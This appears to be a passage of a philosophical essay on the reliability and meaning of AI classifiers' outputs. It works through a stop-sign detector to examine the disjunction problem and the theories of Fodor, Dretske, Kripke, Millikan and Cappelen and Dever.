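A medical system's reliability may also depend on where it is used. The Covid detectors did much worse on X-rays from Valencia. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, although reporters found that many claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the judgment of local doctors. Durán suggests that a system may be reliable only locally, because its developers build their own practices and assumptions into it.

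Watson did not classify images. Agreement with local doctors is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because two hospitals may treat the same cancer differently for good reasons, such as the drugs available. The comparison shows that Watson did not fit local practice, but we would need to know the patients' outcomes to tell how often its advice was worse.

A classifier can also be accurate without helping anyone. Grote and colleagues point out that a hospital needs to know whether doctors make more reliable decisions with the classifier, and that the usual tests can't show this. Ideally, researchers would run randomised trials, but these have methodological problems too.

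### Errors that nobody records

A low error count may only mean that few people were looking. The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars in a November 2025 letter, and Education Week (2026) reports 23 by late January. A district without cameras might have recorded hardly any. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident, but thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. Waymo found the first event it linked to the August release through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation.

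In medicine, the record often leaves out patients whose disease the classifier missed. Suppose a classifier reads X-rays from 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and flags 60 of the sick patients and 40 healthy ones. If doctors do further tests only on the patients it flagged, they will find that 60% of its alarms were correct. The 40 sick patients it missed won't appear in the record unless they come back with symptoms, and even then doctors may not connect their illness with the earlier X-ray. To estimate the number of misses, the hospital would have to test a random sample of the patients the classifier cleared.

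Manufacturers can search for cases their detectors missed, but the search may miss some too. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla dealt with signs partly hidden by leaves, as Andrej Karpathy, then its AI chief, explained in a 2020 talk. Engineers noticed that the system's outlines around such signs flickered. They trained a model to find partly hidden signs and sent it to customers' cars, which returned tens of thousands of similar pictures for further training. This is an efficient way to collect more examples of a known problem, but if neither the original system nor the search model recognised a sign at all, there would be no flickering outline to notice and the car would not return a picture.

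### When the world or the software changes

Even a complete record covers only past cases. Grote and colleagues mention that as the Covid virus mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Using a classifier can also change the cases it is applied to. If a hospital uses one to find a disease early, doctors will treat more patients before the disease becomes obvious, and the advanced cases that were common in the training data will become rarer.

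Engineers can respond by retraining the classifier on recent cases. This makes it better suited to current conditions, but it also changes the weights, so the new version has almost no record. Leaving the weights alone preserves a long record that may no longer apply. As a compromise, engineers can run the new version in the background in the same cars while the old one stays in control, and have people check the scenes where the two disagree before letting the new version drive. This will reveal many new mistakes, though not those that both versions make.

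## Whether training history decides what counts as a mistake

Comparing two versions of a detector requires a standard for deciding which one is wrong. Suppose the new version blinks at a red balloon and the old one doesn't. The new version has made a mistake if it is a stop sign detector, but if it is a detector of stop signs and red balloons, it is right and the old version has missed a balloon.

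The builders wanted the network to detect stop signs, but that may not be what makes its blink at the balloon a mistake. In Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, the philosopher imagines a perverse programmer who decides that the light should announce giraffes and leaves the code alone. It would be odd to say that the network is now a very bad giraffe detector. Alfred has a better suggestion about a similar case, a program that checks moles for cancer. He thinks its training history made it a medical detector, whatever message a programmer later attaches to its output. If he is right, training might also settle whether the blink at the balloon is a mistake.

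### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind have long argued about the same question for thoughts. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it, so a state that dogs cause is about dogs. But a fox in poor light may cause that state too, and the theory then implies that the state is about dogs or foxes and that the person who saw the fox made no mistake. Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form. It is called the disjunction problem because adding another "or" to the content can turn any apparent error into a success.

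Suppose the detector encounters 1,000 stop signs and 20 red balloons. It blinks at 808 of the signs, all the balloons and nothing else.

| What a blink means | True blinks | False blinks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop sign" | 808 | 20 | 192 |
| "Stop sign or red balloon" | 828 | 0 | 192 |
| "Property S" (whatever makes this network blink) | 828 | 0 | 0 |

The network and its blinks are the same in every row. Collecting more blinks won't help the builders choose a row, because they can describe each new blink in all three ways.

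### Dretske's learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske started from a strict definition of information. As Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II* and the chapter after it, a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state, the probability that it is true is 1. The probability of a stop sign given a blink is 808/828, or 97.6%, so these blinks don't carry the information that there is a stop sign. They do carry the information that there is a stop sign or a red balloon. If a blink's content were the same as the information it carries, no blink could be false.

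Dretske's solution was to separate learning from later use. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure the light is good and no foxes or stuffed dogs are around. The learner's state then occurs only with dogs, and this fixes its meaning. The state keeps that meaning after the lessons, so it is false when a fox causes it. Similarly, the blink would get its meaning from the two piles, where it occurred with stop signs and never with balloons, so a blink at a balloon on the road would be a mistake.

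Fodor replied by considering what would have happened if the lessons had gone differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. Suppose a fox causes the learner's "dog" state just after the lessons end. The same fox would also have caused it just before they ended. So even during the lessons, either a dog or a fox would have set off the state, and it occurred only with dogs because the teacher happened to keep foxes away. We might as well say that the learner had learned "dog or fox", in which case the later response to the fox is correct.

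If Dretske answered that the teacher meant the learner to learn about dogs, he would be relying on an intention that is already a thought about dogs, when he wanted to explain how anything comes to be about dogs.

The same argument applies to the detector. If someone had shown the network a balloon just before training ended, the light would have blinked. The learning period therefore fits "stop sign or red balloon" as well as it fits "stop sign". This is the two-pile problem, in which a limited set of examples fits more than one property, and Fodor described it nearly four decades before Cappelen and Dever's book. His conclusion is about what the response means, while theirs is about whether we can rely on it.

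A held-out test is less useful against Fodor's version, for two reasons. First, if one photograph in 10,000 shows a red balloon, a held-out set of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. Second, the test can measure how often the network is wrong only after someone has decided what counts as wrong. If the set does contain a red balloon and the light blinks, the builders count an error only because a person labelled the balloon negative.

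Fodor also complained that there is no clear line between learning a meaning and having learned it. That is a fair point about children, who mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for years, but a network's training ends when its weights stop changing. More importantly, Dretske's defenders can reply that if the training data had included a photograph of a balloon, the light would have blinked at first, but someone would have labelled the photograph negative, and the next adjustments would have made a blink less likely. Because the network would have been corrected, it was arguably learning about stop signs all along. This seems right, but it depends on a labeller who can already tell stop signs from balloons.

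### Fodor's own solution

Fodor's alternative doesn't depend on history. From 1987 he argued that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the reverse, which he called asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause a person's "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if the person learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still cause it. The dependence has to hold at a single time, so it doesn't matter which connection came first.

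To see whether it works for the detector, suppose that S is a large, rounded red patch.

| Change | Do stop signs cause blinks? | Do red balloons cause blinks? |
|---|---|---|
| The network stops responding to such patches | no | no |
| Every town paints its stop signs green | no | yes |
| Manufacturers stop making red balloons | yes | no |

Fodor's test requires that balloons no longer cause blinks if stop signs don't, as in the first row, and that stop signs still cause blinks if balloons don't, as in the third. But those rows describe different kinds of change. Changing only the network's response breaks both connections together, while changing only the things in the world breaks each separately. Cummins makes this objection using the example of mice and shrews that look like them. He admits that Fodor could stipulate a different kind of change for each half of the test, but doubts that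 the result would still explain anything.

The theory has a worse problem when we compare stop signs with S. If the network stops responding to S, it stops responding to stop signs. But if the towns paint their signs green, stop signs no longer cause blinks, while S still does. The connection between stop signs and blinks therefore depends on the connection between S and blinks, but not the reverse, so the theory wrongly implies that the blink means S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for the pattern that a dog produces on the retina. Adding more patterns doesn't restore the dog as the content, because there may then be no single connection on which all the others depend.

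Cappelen and Dever's claim that the link from S "trumps" the link from stop signs was wrong as a claim about causes. Asymmetric dependence offers a better reading of "trumps", that S is the more basic cause. But if the more basic cause determined the content, the detector could never make a mistake, and we wanted a theory that allowed for mistakes.

### What a disposition leaves out

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke gives a reason to doubt any theory built only on present dispositions. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now says that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a rule that gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both rules, as past emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". Kripke rejects the reply that the person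 was disposed to say 125 all along, because people's dispositions cover only a limited range of numbers and include dispositions to make mistakes. His main objection is that facts about what someone *will* say don't settle what they *should* say, which a meaning must do.

The complaint about limited range has little force against a network, because its weights determine an answer for every possible photograph, but the complaint about "should" keeps its full force. A record of the network's response to every photograph a camera could ever take would include the blink at the balloon, but nothing in it would show that the blink was a mistake. Kripke argues similarly that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended, which we can't infer from the machine's behaviour. The designers of the stop sign detector never wrote a rule for recognising stop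 signs, so they can appeal only to the training and its purpose.

### Functions that can go unfulfilled

If a state has the function of indicating something, its failure to do so is a mistake. A fuel gauge, for example, is supposed to indicate the amount of fuel, so it is mistaken if it reads full when someone has filled the tank with water. Dretske moved to a view of this kind in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a state represents a condition if some process recruited it to help control behaviour because it indicated that condition. Training looks like this kind of recruitment, because it keeps the weights that give the photographs the right labels.

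Dretske's strict definition of indicating allows no exceptions during recruitment, but a network gets many photographs wrong while its weights are still changing. Recruitment may also fail to decide between stop signs and S. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it along the earth's magnetic field, down towards the oxygen-free sediment where it can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium upwards to its death. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Earlier bacteria survived by following the field to the sediment, so natural selection favoured indicating both. In the same way, training favoured a response to S and, through it, a response to stop signs.

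Dretske thought that a creature's state represents a distant condition, rather than the nearby signals of it, if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that condition. No fixed list of nearby signals then covers everything the state responds to. The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. A network's list is complete when training ends. The case for the distant condition is stronger if a manufacturer retrains its detector for faded signs, then for a new camera, then for Japan's red triangles. S changes with every version, and what the versions have in common is that they respond to stop signs. That is some reason to say that the whole series has the function of detecting stop signs, but a single network has no such history.

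Ruth Millikan, whose theory is probably the most influential of this kind, looks instead at whatever *uses* the state. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its prey-catching system has survived because those things were often food, so for Millikan the frog's state means "frog food", and a snap at a lead pellet is a mistake. The state needn't be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to help. The function also doesn't depend on a present disposition. In the Stanford entry's example, a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to do so. A network could therefore have the function of detecting stop signs even if it detects them very badly. This gives us a distinction between what the network does and what it is supposed to do, which the printout left out. Defenders of these theories add that "supposed to" only describes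 history here, so Kripke could still ask for a real "ought".

Millikan's theory can also give surprising answers. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley called snorf. The mutation spread for that reason, so on Millikan's theory the state means that the place is free of snorf. Yet if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would willingly go to it. Millikan accepts this result.

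For a detector connected to a car's brakes, the condition that makes its blink useful may be "traffic has to stop here". Suppose a prankster leans a stolen stop sign against a fence beside an open road, and the detector blinks. On Millikan's theory, the blink is a mistake if the engineers kept the versions of the detector that made cars stop in the right places, but correct if the blink got its function from training on labelled photographs.

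A network can also be reliable without having a function that comes from its history. Suppose, however improbably, that a computer fills in a network's weights at random and produces exactly the weights of a trained stop sign detector. The two networks would always respond to the same photographs, and Alfred should trust them equally. But the lucky network has no training history, so on these theories nothing it does counts as a mistake yet. Landau and Keren discuss a similar thought experiment, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. They favour Nicholas Shea's reply that such a copy would acquire content once it began to interact with its surroundings and learn from feedback. The lucky network could acquire content this way only if someone trained it.

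### Stop signs, S or the labels

Changing one thing at a time shows what training is sensitive to. If we keep a photograph of a stop sign but change its label to negative, training makes a blink less likely. If we replace the sign with a balloon and leave the label positive, training still makes a blink more likely. So training selects directly for agreement with the labels. This network came to agree with them through S, and stop signs matter because they led people to write the labels.

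Whether the blink at the balloon is a mistake depends on which candidate is the network's function. If the function is to respond to S, the blink is correct. If it is to agree with the labels, the blink is a mistake, provided a labeller would have labelled the balloon negative. Agreeing with the labels differs from detecting stop signs only when a labeller makes a mistake. Suppose a labeller misses a sign covered in snow, and the network blinks at the photograph. The builders look again, see the sign and correct the label rather than retrain the network not to blink. So in practice they treat the labels as evidence of the standard, which is whether a stop sign is present. But this is a fact about the builders, and training would have adjusted the weights in the same way without it.

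Whether that is a problem depends on what we want to explain. Fodor and Dretske wanted to explain content without assuming any. The Stanford entry on causal theories uses large red octagons as an example of the other kind of meaning, which people give to things by agreement. A theory of what the blink means may rely on the thoughts of the people who built the detector, as a theory of road signs relies on the thoughts of the people who use them.

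### Labels as an anchor

Cappelen and Dever's own account starts from Kripke's theory of names in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone names a baby, others pick up the name, and a later speaker can use it to refer to that person while being wrong about almost everything else about them. A network never points at a baby or intends to use a word as others do, so Cappelen and Dever look for something more abstract that can connect its outputs to what they are about. They find it in the labels and the scoring. In their example, a bank's program gives outputs about high risk because its training compared them with cases that people had labelled for high risk. By the same reasoning, the blink is about stop signs, so blinking at the balloon is a mistake, and so is staying dark in front of a sign with misleading stickers. The programmer with the giraffes doesn't change this, because nobody labelled the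 photographs for giraffes.

Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that this account needs more detail. They imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels thousands of old loans and wrongly marks three reliable customers as high risk. The output could be about being high risk, or about being high risk *or one of those three*. If the content is whatever the cases with the same label share, the disjunction problem returns. It would return even without labelling errors, because the photographs labelled positive share many properties, including S. If the content is what Pat intended to mark, the output is about high risk and the three labels are errors.

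The second version also deals better with artificial examples. Cummins describes a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and one girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. She has still learned to look for mice, because the point of the lessons is to catch one. Similarly, if builders train a detector entirely on computer-drawn stop signs, it would be perverse to call every blink at a real one a mistake.

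Even the choice of error score could affect what counts as a mistake. Cappelen and Dever compare two common scores for a case that really is high risk. When the program lowers its probability of high risk from 0.01 to 0.001, one score rises by less than 2% and the other by 50%. Training with the second score therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly, and may produce a program that groups cases differently. Cappelen and Dever prefer whichever of the resulting accounts of content gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

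For the blinks in the table, a driver who reads them as "stop sign" is right 97.6% of the time, and one who reads them as "stop sign or red balloon" is always right but learns less. In a town without balloons, the first reading is clearly better. On the day of a balloon festival, the second might give the driver more knowledge. In the bank's case, Cappelen and Dever accept that the best reading varies with the mix of customers and the bank's policies. It is harder to accept that a festival could turn a mistaken blink into a correct one.

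In later work, Cappelen and Dever are less sure that the content will be one of ours. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they imagine a system that searches medical records, weather and traffic data for the cause of falling lifespans and finds a pattern we have no word for. They argue that such a system could have contents that match none of our categories. But they distinguish it from classifiers like the stop sign detector, which are useful only if their outputs answer questions we have already asked. If a blink meant S, the driver would still need to know how often S goes with stop signs.

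### Mistakes as failed predictions

Researchers who study the inside of networks face the disjunction problem too. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss a network with an internal signal for horses that also responds to a cow at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations will conclude that the signal has two unrelated meanings, when the network may have mistaken the cow for a horse. Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training optimised the signal for, although Wentworth doubts that this is the best approach.

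A reader raised a version of Fodor's objection. If no cow at night ever came up during selection, past selection can't show that the response is a malfunction. The reader suggested that the response is instead a mistake if *future* selection will correct it. On this view, the detector's blink at the balloon is a mistake if the builders will train it away. But then a blink in the last car before the manufacturer closes down couldn't be a mistake, which seems wrong. Another reader doubted that single units have functions at all, because training selects for the output of the whole network. A network could recognise everything perfectly even if its units responded to odd mixtures, provided the mixtures cancelled out.

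Another reply, which doesn't appeal to functions, is that taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions. If someone confidently expects to see a horse when the torch comes on, but sees a cow, they were wrong. If they thought brown fur and black and white patches were equally likely, their concept may have been "horse or cow at night". This gives a clear test and explains why the difference matters to the person holding the torch.

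The blinking light predicts nothing, so we can't apply the test until we connect the detector to something that does. Suppose the car also predicts the next picture from its camera. After a blink, it predicts that the red patch will stay on top of a pole, but the patch is a balloon and drifts away. We can compare the predicted pixels with the real ones without knowing what either picture is about, which is an advantage over theories that rely on a teacher's intentions. But the test misses some mistakes, because a billboard with a stop sign on it and the prankster's sign by the fence both stay where the car predicts. For the test to count those as mistakes, the car would also need to predict something else, such as whether other drivers stop.

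Landau and Keren also think that content depends on what a system does with a state. In their 2026 paper, they say that a serious claim about what a model represents must identify the internal states that carry the content, and show how later parts of the system use them and how those states contribute to success or failure at a task. They question whether it makes sense to ask what a model represents apart from any task. If it doesn't, the same trained network, with the same training history, could be wrong about the prankster's sign in a car and right about it in a program that sorts photographs.

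### Whether reliability and content come to the same thing

Cappelen and Dever end their argument against the evidence view by conjecturing that a full theory of dispositions, reliability and evidence will come very close to a theory of content, so that "the Evidence and the Content strategies will merge".

This has some merit, because we can't calculate a detector's reliability until we have said what makes an output correct. The detector finds 80.8% of the signs, but that figure measures its reliability only if its job is to find stop signs. A theory of reliability also has to say which cases count, and the answer, like many theories of content, usually depends on what people use the detector for.

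But Alfred can avoid most of this by choosing the category himself. People who count tree rings can ask how well the rings indicate a tree's age or how well they indicate past droughts, and nothing about the tree makes either question the right one. Alfred can likewise ask how often a blink goes with a stop sign, with a red balloon or with a place where cars have to stop. Each question has its own answer, and he needs only the one that matters to him. He doesn't need a theory of content to settle which of these the blink is *supposed* to go with, because he never claimed that it was supposed to go with anything.

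The archive network also makes a complete merger unlikely. People labelled its photographs for stop signs, so on Cappelen and Dever's account its blinks are about stop signs. On the road, it would blink at white dots and fail to blink at nearly every stop sign. We would be right to call each of those failures a mistake because of the network's training history, but that history would give us no reason to expect fewer of them.
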